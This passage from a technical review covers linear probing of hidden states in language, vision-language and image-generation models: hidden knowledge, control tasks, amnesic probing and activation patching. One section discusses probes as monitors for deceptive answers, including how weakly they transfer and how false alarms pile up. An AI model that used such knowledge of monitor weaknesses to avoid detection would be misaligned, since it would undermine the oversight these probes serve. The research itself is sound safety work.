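| TriviaQA | Mistral-7B | 63% | 65% | 62% |
| TriviaQA | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 63% | 67% | 71% |
| TriviaQA | Llama-3-8B | 66% | 68% | 68% |
| TriviaQA | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 69% | 71% | 73% |
| Math | Mistral-7B | 25% | 49% | 60% |
| Math | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 55% | 57% | 70% |
| Math | Llama-3-8B | 30% | 62% | 70% |
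| Math | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 89% | 91% | 91% |

On TriviaQA, the probe was between three points worse and four points better than taking the most frequent answer. On the arithmetic problems, it added between 0 and 13 points. The base Mistral model rose from 25% with greedy decoding to 60% with the probe on those problems, but taking the most frequent answer gained 24 of those 35 points without any access to hidden states. Most of the gap was therefore due to greedy decoding being a poor way to get answers out of that model.

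Winobias tests whether a model can identify whom a pronoun refers to in sentences designed to expose gender stereotypes. Choosing answers with the probe beat choosing the most frequent answer by 21 and 18 points in the base models and by 2 and 7 in the tuned ones. The labels may have helped more here than elsewhere, since a probe can learn from them not to rely on the stereotype.

Orgad and colleagues emphasise the questions to which the tuned Mistral gave the same wrong answer at least half the time but the correct one at least once. Asked which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, it answered Caerleon 29 times and Blaenavon, the correct answer, once. The probe chose Blaenavon. On TriviaQA questions of this kind, the probe was right 53% of the time, compared with 11% for greedy decoding.

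This is good evidence that the hidden states hold information that the most frequent answer does not reflect. But these questions were selected because the most frequent answer was wrong, so voting scores zero on them by definition. On questions the model mostly answered correctly, the probe scored 89% and voting scored 99%. The four-point gain across all questions is the net result of both effects.

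### Ranking every candidate

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, turned the idea of hidden knowledge into a definition. Take a question with a set $A$ of correct answers and a set $W$ of plausible wrong ones, and any score $S$ computed from the model. The model's knowledge of the question, relative to that score, is the share of pairs that the score puts in the right order:

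$$K_q=\frac{1}{|A|\,|W|}\sum_{a\in A}\sum_{w\in W}\mathbf{1}\big[S(q,a)>S(q,w)\big]$$

External scores use only the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens. One such score is the probability that the model writes the answer. Another, called P(True), is the probability that the model replies "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. Internal scores may use hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a significantly higher average $K$ than every external one.

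The group's example is the question of which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma-2-9B gave the candidates these scores:

| Candidate | Correct | Probability of writing it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
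| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈0 | ≈0 | 0.002 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The model's generation probability ranks "Volvo" above three wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" above none, so $K=3/8$. P(True) orders five pairs correctly, and the probe orders all eight correctly. The probe's scores therefore meet the definition of perfect knowledge, which depends only on order, even though both correct answers score below 0.5 and a classifier with the usual threshold would call them wrong.

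The full study uses about 1,700 questions on who married whom, who made a product, who wrote a book and which label released a record. For each of three models with seven to nine billion parameters, Gekhman's group sampled 1,000 answers per question and added the correct answer if it was not among them. They trained the probe on about 2,000 separate questions and used a small development set to choose the layer. The probe had a higher average $K$ than the best external score for all three models and all four types of question. The average relative gap was 40%, so if the external $K$ were 0.5, the internal $K$ would be 0.7. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

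P(True) was the best external score in every case. Asking the models to check a proposed answer therefore reveals some of what they fail to write, without the need for a probe.

This design meets most of the fairness conditions. All the scores rank the same candidates, and a random order gives each score a $K$ of about 0.5. A general tendency to reply "True" cannot produce the gap, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the order unchanged. However, only the probe has the advantage of training on labels, so it could have learned, for instance, that the fuller form of a company's name is more often correct. Training the same kind of probe on a much weaker model, with the same questions and answers, would show how much such patterns contribute.

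Gekhman and colleagues also looked for answers that the models never write. In 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. When the researchers added the correct answer by hand, the probe ranked it above every wrong candidate in 9% of all questions, or about 16% of those without a correct sample. A random ranking would put the correct answer first one time in five if there were four wrong candidates, as in the Volvo example, and one time in 51 if there were 50. A thousand samples on an obscure question probably include many different wrong answers, so chance is unlikely to explain the result, but the strength of the evidence depends on how many there were.

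The practical benefit is small so far. Averaged over the models, greedy decoding answered 21.2% of the questions correctly. Choosing the most probable of the sampled answers raised this to 22.3%, and choosing among them with the probe raised it to 23.7%. The probe reached 32.0% when the sampled answers always included the correct one, but guaranteeing that requires already knowing the answer.

### Vision-language models and their encoders

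A vision-language model adds a vision encoder to a language model. The encoder turns the image into vectors, a small projection network maps them into the language model's input space, and the language model processes them together with the text. Researchers can therefore probe the visual information both before and after the language model receives it.

*Vision language models are blind* (2024) tested models on very simple tasks, such as deciding whether two circles overlap. Linear probes showed that the encoders of two open models held enough information to solve tasks that the models failed. *Response Wide Shut?* (Chandhok, Fan and colleagues, 2025) extended such tests to three stages: the encoder, the projection and the language model's output.

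*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen et al., 2025) compared vision-language models with a direct readout of their own encoders on six tasks, including judging depth and finding the same point in two images. The full models did much worse than their encoders, often close to chance. Probes of the visual representations at every layer of the language model had accuracy similar to the encoder's, so loss of visual information within the language model wasn't the main problem. Tuning a few trainable vectors in front of the prompt helped only a little, so the wording of the question wasn't the main problem either. Fine-tuning the language model helped more than fine-tuning the encoder or the projection. The original models' choices also resembled those they made with no image, which suggests that they relied on patterns learned from text instead of visual evidence.

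The readout has an easier task than the model, though. It matches a point by comparing features at locations the experimenter supplies, whereas the model must also find the marked points and connect the result to a letter.

Zhang (2026), in *Seen but Unsaid*, measured how much this matters in newer models: Qwen3-VL in four sizes, InternVL3.5-8B and Gemma-3-12B. Each question shows a reference point or shape in one image and four lettered options in another, so guessing gives 25%. One probe reads only the token position from which the model produces its answer, so the probe and the answer are computed from the same input. Zhang also calibrated the answers by fitting a small classifier to the model's probabilities for the four letters, using the same labelled development questions as the probe. This removes simple biases, such as a preference for the letter A.

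When the matching shapes were random closed curves ("squiggles") copied exactly from one image to the other, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 41% correctly. The probe at the answer position reached 64%, and the readout with supplied locations reached 100%. The 100% is nearly meaningless as a measure of the model, because the matching shapes are identical in every pixel and comparing the input directly would also find them. The fair comparison is between the probe and the calibrated answers, which gives a gap of 21.3 points for the 8B model (95% interval 17.9 to 24.6) and 6.0 points for the 2B model.

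The gap disappeared on photographs. The table gives values, in percentage points, for finding the same physical point in two views of a scene and for finding the corresponding part of another object of the same kind.

| Task | Model | Answer-position probe minus calibrated answers | Readout at supplied regions minus answer-position probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same point | Qwen3-VL-8B | +2.6 | +5.8 |
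| Same point | InternVL3.5-8B | +0.6 | +37.0 |
| Same point | Gemma-3-12B | +1.0 | +18.1 |
| Corresponding part | Qwen3-VL-8B | −2.7 | +16.3 |
| Corresponding part | InternVL3.5-8B | −5.9 | +25.9 |
| Corresponding part | Gemma-3-12B | −5.3 | +14.3 |

In the photographs, the visual tokens contain information about the match, but little more of it reaches the answer position than the model already uses. With the squiggles, the result of the comparison reaches the answer position, but the model does not use it in its output. A readout at supplied locations shows a large gap in both cases, so it cannot distinguish the two problems, which need different fixes. Training only the attention heads that compare the two images, 0.02% of the parameters, recovered 25 to 28 points on the object-part task.

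Zhang disputes an explanation given in *VLMs Need Words* (2026), which found that the gap between probe accuracy and answer accuracy is much larger for things without names. In one result Zhang cites from Shahgir and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-2B matched 29.0% of squiggles correctly while a readout of its hidden states reached 74.2%, but that readout also used supplied locations. When Zhang placed the probe at the answer position, the gaps for squiggles and nameable shapes differed by only 1.8 points in the 8B model and 2.8 in the 2B model. Names raised probe and answer accuracy by similar amounts. The two studies used different answer formats, and *VLMs Need Words* also tested faces, so Zhang's result settles the question only for simple shapes.

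Other recent work also places the failure after the encoder, but without this kind of matched comparison. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) tested whether models can judge the slant of a surface from its texture. A probe recovered almost nothing about slant from the patch embeddings in Qwen2.5-VL-3B's encoder ($R^2=0.03$), but the encoder's later features captured geometry about as well as those of MAE. Probes on three other models gave consistent results. *Seeing but Not Believing* used attention instead of probes and found that deeper layers often attend to the right part of the image even when the answer is wrong. This is weaker evidence than decoding the answer with a probe, since a model may attend to the right region and still misread what is there.

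Probes can also underestimate what a model encodes. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) retrained each probe 1,000 times on shuffled answers to find the score it could reach by chance. According to the paper, a score near this level does not prove that the information is absent, because the probes read averaged features.

These results provide little evidence about the largest text models of 2026. The two text studies that matched candidates used models with at most nine billion parameters. In Zhang's study, the gap for exact copies grew from the 2B to the 4B version of Qwen3-VL but shrank from the 8B to the 32B version.

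### Middle layers and last layers

Language models are much like SiTs in where a probe works best. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) compared layers on 32 tasks that use the hidden states as text embeddings, and found that intermediate layers often gave better features than the last one. They attribute this to middle layers striking the best balance between compressing the input and preserving the useful signal. The tasks measure how useful the features are, but not how well the model writes.

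The last layer has a narrower job. Apart from a normalisation, the model computes its next-token probabilities from the final hidden state with a single linear map:

$$p(\text{next token})=\mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,h_L)$$

Suppose a model is about to write "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford". At the first position, the final hidden state has to favour "The", even if earlier layers already encode "Hartford". A probe for the answer may then be more accurate in the middle of the network than at the end. This does not harm the output, because the model can compute "Hartford" again five words later. Similarly, a generator's last layers have to encode the velocity, whatever else the hidden state contains.

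Studies reviewed in *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) found that in multilingual models, the similarity between representations of different languages grew until about three quarters of the way through the network and then declined. In a toy example, a middle layer stores the concept "dog" with strength 3 and the language with strength 1, using a separate coordinate for each language. The English vector is (3, 1, 0) and the French vector is (3, 0, 1), so their cosine similarity is 0.9. The last layer needs to produce "dog" in English and "chien" in French. If it gives the two words orthogonal directions, the cosine similarity falls to 0. Similarity between languages can therefore fall because the last layers are turning a shared concept into different words, even if the representation has not become worse.

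Information can also become decodable too late to be useful. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues argue in *Too Late to Recall* that a vision-language model must form a representation of something in a picture before it can retrieve what it learned about that thing from text. A written question supplies the name from the first layer, but when the model is shown a picture, the name may emerge only after the layers that normally retrieve facts. A probe on a late layer would then identify a landmark in the picture correctly while the model gets its date wrong. As in a SiT aligned at layer 16, too few layers may remain to use the representation, though here the problem is also what those layers have learned to do.

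A model may be able to put only some of its decodable contents into words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic in July 2026, describes a set of internal representations that the model can report. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists whose theory of consciousness inspired the work, place this set, the "J-space", in a band of intermediate layers. According to a summary posted online as *A global emergent workspace in language models (J-space)*, these patterns are smaller in magnitude than other representations but have a causal role in tasks that need flexible reasoning. For example, when "France" is active in the J-space, the model can go on to the country's capital, currency or continent. When the J-space was blocked, Claude still conversed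 normally but lost its more complex abilities.

If this is right, a probe's result can differ from the model's report because the probe reads everything in a layer, while the model can report only part of it. But the same summary lists recalling simple facts among the tasks that do not need the J-space. The hidden answers in *Inside-Out* are simple facts, so a failure to enter the J-space does not obviously explain why the models never write them.

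### Adding a loss to a middle layer

The closest equivalent of alignment depth in a language model is a loss that makes translations of a sentence similar at one chosen layer:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{next token}}-\lambda\,\cos\big(\bar h_l^{\,\text{en}},\,\bar h_l^{\,\text{fr}}\big)$$

where $\bar h_l$ is the average hidden state of the sentence at layer $l$. In the toy example, a cosine of 0.9 at a middle layer still leaves the language in two weak coordinates, and later layers can amplify them. At the last layer only the map $W_U$ follows. If the two final hidden states became identical at some position, the model would predict the same next word in English and in French, and at least one prediction would usually be wrong. One would therefore expect such a loss to do more harm near the output, as in image generators.

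Testing this requires two measurements at every alignment depth. The first, of the internal representations, could be how often a sentence's nearest neighbour in the other language is its own translation, measured at both a fixed layer and the aligned layer. The second, of the output, would be the share of questions the model answers correctly in each language. An improvement in the first measurement alone would show only that the alignment loss worked as designed.

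Early-exit training adds a different loss. It applies the output map to intermediate layers as well, so that the model can stop there for easy tokens and save computation:

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{l} w_l\;\mathrm{CE}\big(\mathrm{softmax}(W_U h_l),\,y\big)$$

Here CE is the cross-entropy loss, $y$ is the true next token and $w_l$ is the weight of layer $l$. The target is the same as at the last layer, so an exit near the output should do little harm. An early exit trains layers to predict a word before they have fully used the context, and may crowd out information that later layers need. Early losses are therefore expected to do more harm than late ones, as in the locally trained image classifiers and unlike in REPA. A test of this would also have to probe the same layers for something other than the next word, such as the facts in *Inside-Out*, because an exit's accuracy is itself a measure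 of output.

### Detecting false and deceptive answers

Probes are attractive as monitors because they can flag wrong answers that look correct. They work fairly well within one type of question, with an AUC of 0.85 on TriviaQA. Orgad and colleagues also tested each probe on datasets it had not seen. Most scores were above chance, but hardly any were better than a score computed from the output probabilities alone. The probes transferred mainly between similar tasks, such as two sets of factual questions. A monitor that does well on trivia may therefore add nothing on medical or legal questions unless it is trained on them.

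The errors that matter most, those a model repeats, may also be the hardest to detect. Orgad's group trained further probes to predict from a single answer how the model behaves across 30 attempts. On TriviaQA, AUC was 0.84 to 0.90 for questions that drew many different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for those on which the model kept repeating the same mistake. Uncertainty is evidently easier to detect from the hidden states than confident error. This varies with the task, since the AUC for repeated mistakes was 0.69 to 0.91 on the arithmetic problems.

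A model that deceives gives a false answer although it encodes the true one, but this combination is not enough to show deception. The models in *Inside-Out* produced it on 9% of questions about things such as record labels and bus manufacturers, though nothing in the set-up encouraged deception.

Suppose a monitor treats this pattern as deception and wrongly flags 9% of honest answers. If 10 of 10,000 answers are deceptive and the monitor catches nine of them, it also flags 899 honest ones, so only about 1% of the flagged answers are deceptive. The 9% comes from unusually hard questions and the other figures are invented, but when deception is rare, even a much lower false-alarm rate can mean that most flagged answers are honest.

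A probe for deception has to distinguish lies from honest mistakes, which may look alike inside the model. Its training and test data should include false answers that the model gives on instruction, as well as honest mistakes by the same model on questions where a correctness probe ranks the true answer first. If a test set contrasts instructed lies only with correct answers, it cannot show whether the probe detects deception or any false answer.

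## What a probing result shows about where a capability is located

Probe accuracy in an unaligned SiT-XL/2 peaks at layer 20. Concluding from this that the network recognises the object at that layer involves several claims, and each needs its own evidence. The same applies to concluding from a similar peak in a language model that the model stores the answer there.

### Five claims and their tests

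| Claim about a property and a layer | Test |
|---|---|
| The hidden state contains information about the property | Some decoder, however complex, predicts the property better than guessing on new data |
| The property is linearly decodable | A linear probe predicts it on new data |
| The network uses the information | Changing only this information changes the output as expected |
| This layer computes the property | The layer's input has the property only in a less usable form, and its update supplies the form that the output depends on |
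| The capability depends on this layer | Removing or replacing the layer's update harms this capability more than others |

A linear probe directly tests only whether information is linearly decodable. If the probe succeeds, the information must also be present, because a decoder cannot recover information that is absent. A failed probe is much weaker evidence of absence, since the information may be present in a form that a linear map cannot recover. Probe accuracy, whether high or low, does not settle the other three claims.

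### An unused coordinate and a product of two signs

Suppose a network receives two independent signs, $a$ and $b$, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. Its first hidden state holds both, and the next two layers each double the first coordinate:

$$h_1=(a,b),\qquad h_2=(2a,b),\qquad h_3=(4a,b),\qquad \text{output}=1\times 4a+0\times b$$

| $a$ | $b$ | $h_3$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | (4, 1) | 4 |
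| +1 | −1 | (4, −1) | 4 |
| −1 | +1 | (−4, 1) | −4 |
| −1 | −1 | (−4, −1) | −4 |

A probe that takes the sign of the second coordinate recovers $b$ with 100% accuracy at every layer. But $b$ has zero weight in the output, and no layer uses it. It stays in the residual stream only because nothing removes it. A probe recovers $a$ equally well, so probe accuracy cannot show which sign determines the output.

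Trained networks can behave in the same way. *Probing Artificial Neural Networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) cites an experiment in which Ravichander and colleagues randomly inserted a property into half of the inputs, and their probes could decode it.

The opposite failure needs only a different label. Keep the hidden state $(a,b)$, but let the label be the product $ab$, which is +1 when the signs agree and −1 when they differ. A linear probe gives each input the score $w_1a+w_2b+c$. With all three numbers at zero, the gradient of its training loss with respect to $w$ is proportional to

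$$(1,1)+(-1,-1)-(1,-1)-(-1,1)=(0,0)$$

The gradient for $c$ is also zero, because the two labels are equally common. Since the loss is convex, this point is its minimum. The trained probe therefore gives each label a probability of 0.5 for every input, which is chance. (A line could put three of the four points on the correct side, but ordinary probe training does not choose it.)

The next layer needs only two units to compute the label:

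$$u=\max(0,a+b),\qquad v=\max(0,-a-b),\qquad \text{output}=u+v-1$$

| $a$ | $b$ | $u$ | $v$ | Output | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The network uses exactly the information that the linear probe missed. After this layer, a probe on $u$ and $v$ has 100% accuracy.

Something similar seems to have happened with OthelloGPT, a transformer trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026), linear probes classified pieces as black or white with only 62–75% accuracy. When Nanda and colleagues trained probes to distinguish the current player's pieces from the opponent's, accuracy reached 99% at the fourth layer. A piece's colour is the product of two signs, one for whether the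 piece belongs to the current player and one for whether that player is black. Someone who had tried only the labels "black" and "white" could easily have concluded that the network represents the board poorly.

### Rising accuracy without new information

Accuracy rose from 50% to 100% in the product example, although the hidden states before and after the layer both determine the label completely. The data-processing inequality, which also applied to the locally trained classifiers, makes this point general. If each layer computes its hidden states only from those of the previous layer, then for an input $x$ and a property $y$

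$$I(h_{l+1};y)\;\le\; I(h_l;y)\;\le\; I(x;y)$$

where $I$ is again mutual information, which therefore cannot rise with depth. If probe accuracy nevertheless rises, the layers must have changed the format of the information.

Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference between containing information and presenting it in a usable form by comparing a picture of a lion with a hexadecimal dump of a file. The dump contains more information, but a person could recognise the danger in time only from the picture. According to Ivanova and colleagues, neuroscientists use the phrase "decoding from the retina" for the mistake of assuming that part of the nervous system performs a task because a decoder can perform it using that part's activity. A powerful enough decoder might identify objects from retinal activity, but this would not show that the retina recognises objects.

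The inequality's conditions can fail in image generators. In a DiT or SiT, class information could actually increase with depth if the experimenter supplied the true label instead of the null label.

The inequality also applies to the full set of hidden states, not to their average over the patches. Two arrangements of the same bird and sky patches have the same average, but a later layer can compare the patches and write the result into each of them. The average then contains new information, even though the full set of hidden states has gained none. The hidden state at a single token of a language model can also gain information between layers, because attention can bring it in from other tokens, so a probe there has the same limitation.

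The rise in accuracy up to layer 20 of a SiT therefore reflects reformatting, including this kind of gathering across patches. The fall after layer 20 is harder to interpret, because the last layers may have discarded class information or only made it harder to decode linearly. Comparisons between two networks are ambiguous in the same way. If deeper alignment does raise accuracy at a fixed layer, the network may have made the class easier to decode there, or it may have lost less class information before that layer.

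### Information that a given decoder can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this idea of format into a quantity. It depends on a family $V$ of permitted predictors, for example all linear classifiers. In the notation of *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026), the usable information that $X$ provides about $Y$ is

$$I_V(X\to Y)=H_V(Y)-H_V(Y\mid X)$$

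$H_V(Y\mid X)$ is the lowest average log loss, in bits, that any predictor in the family can achieve when it receives $X$. $H_V(Y)$ is the lowest loss without $X$.

For the product of two signs, a predictor without any input has a loss of 1 bit. A linear classifier that receives $(a,b)$ still gives both labels a probability of 0.5, so its loss is also 1 bit and the usable information is zero. After the next layer, the loss can get arbitrarily close to zero, so the usable information is 1 bit. The mutual information is 1 bit both before and after that layer.

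Computation can create usable information, although it cannot create mutual information, by the data-processing inequality. For example, decrypting a text creates usable information for a reader who lacks the key. If the family of allowed functions contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information.

The result depends on the choice of $V$. *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* (Kriegeskorte and Douglas, 2018) argues for linear decoders in neuroscience because a downstream neuron could perform the same readout directly. This argument applies only partly to transformers. An attention or feed-forward unit starts with a linear map, but a whole layer can also compute products, as in the sign example. Usable information for linear classifiers therefore measures how easily a single linear map can extract a property, not how much a later layer could extract.

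### Control tasks

High accuracy can also come from what the probe learns during its own training. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested this on ELMo, a language model whose vector for each word depends on the sentence. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech. For the control task, they randomly assigned each distinct word one of 45 tags and kept that tag wherever the word occurred, whatever its role in the sentence. A probe can succeed at this task only by identifying words and memorising their tags.

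Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A linear probe on ELMo's first layer reached 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5. Its higher accuracy on the real task provides almost no evidence, since it could learn nearly any assignment of tags to words. Dropout, a common way to limit what such probes can learn, did not reliably raise selectivity. Reducing the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6, with accuracy on the real task at 97.2%.

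Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. The table gives results for linear probes. The untrained network in the first row applies random weights to ELMo's trained word vectors.

| Representation | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network on ELMo's word vectors | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

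The first layer is slightly better by accuracy, but the second is clearly better by selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer keeps word identity in a more accessible form, which helps with both tasks. They describe the second layer's advantage as consistent across all probes and both of their language tasks. Their results contain one exception, a probe for grammatical links between words that had a selectivity of 6.7 on the first layer and 6.2 on the second.

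Later work disputes what the control task measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real English but has only one tag in the control task, so the best control model just memorises words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a method that reached 74.5% on the control task, 19.8 points below its accuracy on the real task. That gap, its selectivity, was the smallest of any method tested, but the paper's other evidence indicated that the method was the most selective. Such conflicts arise partly because hidden states encode word identity, so a high control score can reflect the representation as well as the probe.

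*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes an alternative measure, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the hidden states. A complicated probe can reduce the bits needed for the labels, but describing the probe then takes more bits. The measure reflects how easily a probe extracts the property, and it needs less tuning of the probe.

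The best control depends on which shortcut one wants to rule out. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which hidden states from a language model's written reasoning will recover the answer when patched into another run. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.28 in AUC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

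Image classification has no direct counterpart to a word that recurs in both training and test text. The validation photographs are new, so memorising the training images helps a probe little, and an untrained network is usually a more informative control.

### Networks with random weights

Untrained layers can make a property easier to decode. Alain and Bengio probed a small untrained network on handwritten digits, and its random layers reduced the probe's test error from 8% to 2%. A wide random layer computes many nonlinear functions of its input, and a linear map can combine them into a good approximation of the property.

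*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) shows that, under mild conditions, the error of such an approximation goes to zero as the number of random features grows. In the paper's simulation, about 100 features were enough to decode two hidden variables nearly perfectly. The paper also tests DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, by decoding the positions of people and animals from 10,000 drawn scenes in each of two visual styles. The trained encoder had an $R^2$ of 0.88, while the same architecture with random weights had 0.33. These figures use one fixed regularisation penalty, which puts the random features at a disadvantage, and tuning the penalty for the random network raised its $R^2$ to 0.66. Training clearly helped, but the benefit looks more than twice as large when the random baseline is left untuned.

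They also propose predicting in reverse, from the property to the features. Suppose the features are $(z,\,3n)$, where $z$ and $n$ are independent and each has a variance of 1. A linear probe recovers $z$ perfectly. In the other direction, $z$ explains only its own share of the total variance:

$$R^2_{\mathrm{rev}}=\frac{1}{1+9}=0.1$$

For the drawn scenes, the reverse $R^2$ was 0.18 for the trained encoder and 0.02 for the random one. Positions are therefore easy to decode from DINOv3 but account for a small part of its features. The large DINOv3 model had a higher ordinary $R^2$ than the small one (0.914 versus 0.855) but a lower reverse $R^2$ (0.169 versus 0.257), so the two measures can move in opposite directions.

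In a third test, the probe was trained on one visual style and applied to the other. The correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 with the trained encoder and from 0.51 to 0.23 with the random one. The trained encoder kept its advantage when the style changed, which is better evidence of a stable representation than high accuracy within one style.

None of these tests measures whether the network uses a property, because the variance along a direction doesn't determine how much weight the next layer gives it. Kutluozen and colleagues ask whether a property dominates the geometry of a representation. A low reverse $R^2$ shows that it doesn't, but the network may still rely on the property.

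For a DiT, the usual random baseline, a probe on an untrained network, would be too easy to beat, because an untrained DiT's layers leave the patch embeddings unchanged. A fairer baseline would give the layers' updates random, nonzero scales. Yu and colleagues report no random baseline in their depth comparison. This matters little for the claim that their networks learned to make classes decodable, since a random network is very unlikely to reach accuracies near 70% over 1,000 classes. It matters more for the differences of one or two points between depths, which could come partly from passing through more layers.

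### Removing the information

To test whether a network uses a property, researchers have to change the hidden state and observe the output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, review the main methods. Amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, removes the direction $w$ that a linear probe uses:

$$\tilde h = h-\frac{h^\top w}{\|w\|^2}\,w$$

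Removing the component of the hidden state $h=(3,4)$ along the probe direction $w=(1,0)$ leaves $(0,4)$. A new probe may still recover the property along another direction, so the procedure repeats until no linear probe can. The network then continues from the modified state.

In the example with the unused coordinate, removing $b$ leaves the output at 4 or −4, whereas removing $a$ sets it to zero. The test correctly shows that the output depends on $a$ and not on $b$, even though a probe recovers the sign of each equally well. Elazar and colleagues found a similar result in the language model BERT, where a property's probe accuracy did not correlate with its importance for predicting words.

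Removing a probe's direction from a hidden state can damage more than the property the probe was trained to detect. Suppose a hidden state is $(p,q)$, the output depends only on $q$, and $p$ and $q$ are correlated in the probe's training data. The probe for $p$ may then learn the direction $(0.6,0.8)$. For the input $(1,1)$, removal subtracts $1.4\times(0.6,0.8)$ and leaves $(0.16,-0.12)$. The output changes from 1 to −0.12, although the network never uses $p$. Two useful checks are to remove a random direction of the same size and to measure whether probes can still recover other properties.

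Separating ImageNet's 1,000 classes linearly can take up to 999 directions, and a hidden state in SiT-L/2 has only 1,024 numbers. Removing all linear class information could therefore delete almost the whole hidden state, so bad images afterwards would be weak evidence that the generator uses the class. A coarser property such as "animal or artefact" would make a better test because it needs far fewer directions.

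Removal can also miss information that the network uses. Let $a$ now be 0 or 1, with two copies $c_1=c_2=a$ and an output of $\max(c_1,c_2)$. Deleting one copy doesn't change the output, because the other still equals $a$, but deleting both makes the output 0 even when $a=1$. A later layer may also recompute a deleted property from other tokens or patches. Barez and colleagues therefore warn that unchanged performance does not prove that the network ignores the information. Linear removal also misses the product of two signs, because a probe at chance identifies no direction to remove.

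Even a successful test does not show which layer performs the computation. As Ivanova and colleagues point out, removing part-of-speech information from an early layer will impair a language model even if the model processes parts of speech several layers later. In the product example, setting $a$ to zero in the first hidden state breaks the output, although only the next layer combines the signs.

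### Swapping the information

Activation patching replaces part of a hidden state instead of deleting it. The experimenter runs the network on two inputs, $x_1$ with the property and $x_2$ without it, and copies the relevant part from one run to the other:

$$\tilde h(x_2)=h(x_2)+P\big(h(x_1)-h(x_2)\big)$$

Here $P$ keeps only the directions that the probe uses. If the output for $x_2$ moves towards the output for $x_1$, the network uses something in those directions. The patched values come from a real input, so patching usually disturbs the network less than setting them to zero. But the patched activation may combine values that never occur together naturally.

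Patching $a=+1$ into a run with $a=-1$ at any one of $h_1$, $h_2$ or $h_3$ changes the doubling network's output from −4 to 4. This shows that the information passes through all three places, but it doesn't show that any of them computes it.

Averaging over many inputs can hide the effect of a patch. In the network that multiplies two signs, patching $a=+1$ into a run with $a=-1$ changes the output from −1 to 1 when $b=+1$ and from 1 to −1 when $b=-1$. The average change is zero, even though the patch reverses the output every time. Researchers have to look at individual pairs of runs, or choose pairs for which they can predict the direction of the change.

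To show that a layer computes a property, researchers need to combine several results. The property should be much harder to decode with a probe before the layer than with one after it. Removing the layer's update should make the property hard to decode again, and patching the direction that the layer creates should change the output. Together, these results rule out that the property only passed through the layer or that later layers don't use it. They don't rule out that the network also computes the property elsewhere.

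Researchers can more easily test whether a network depends on a layer, by deleting or replacing the layer's update. *AG-REPA* and RARE, the methods for choosing where to align a generator, show that dependence scores vary with how damage is measured and what the researcher is trying to choose. The result also depends on how long the network has to adapt. Deleting a layer shows whether the finished network needs it, while retraining without the layer shows whether the architecture does. Other layers may learn to compensate during retraining, so a network can depend heavily on a layer even when the same architecture would work well if trained without it.

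### The best place to probe, edit or steer

A causal test of where a model uses information may not identify the best place to change that information. Causal tracing, a form of activation patching, corrupts a question so that a language model no longer recalls a fact. It then restores one of the original hidden states and measures how much the probability of the correct answer recovers. Editing methods such as ROME use the results to choose which weights to change to replace a fact.

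In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether tracing shows which feed-forward layer is best to edit. It did not when they overwrote a stored fact with a new one. In one variant of the editing task, tracing results were related to editing success, but the layer's position still predicted success far better.

The doubling network shows why this can happen. For $a=-1$ the output is −4. Adding 2 to the first coordinate at $h_1$, 4 at $h_2$ or 8 at $h_3$ changes it to 4. All three edits work regardless of where the network originally obtained the sign. In a real network, edits in some places will also damage other facts less than edits elsewhere. Tracing measures how information currently flows through the network, but the effect of an edit depends on how the later layers respond to the change.

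Steering adds a vector to the hidden state while the model runs:

$$\tilde h_l=h_l+\alpha v$$

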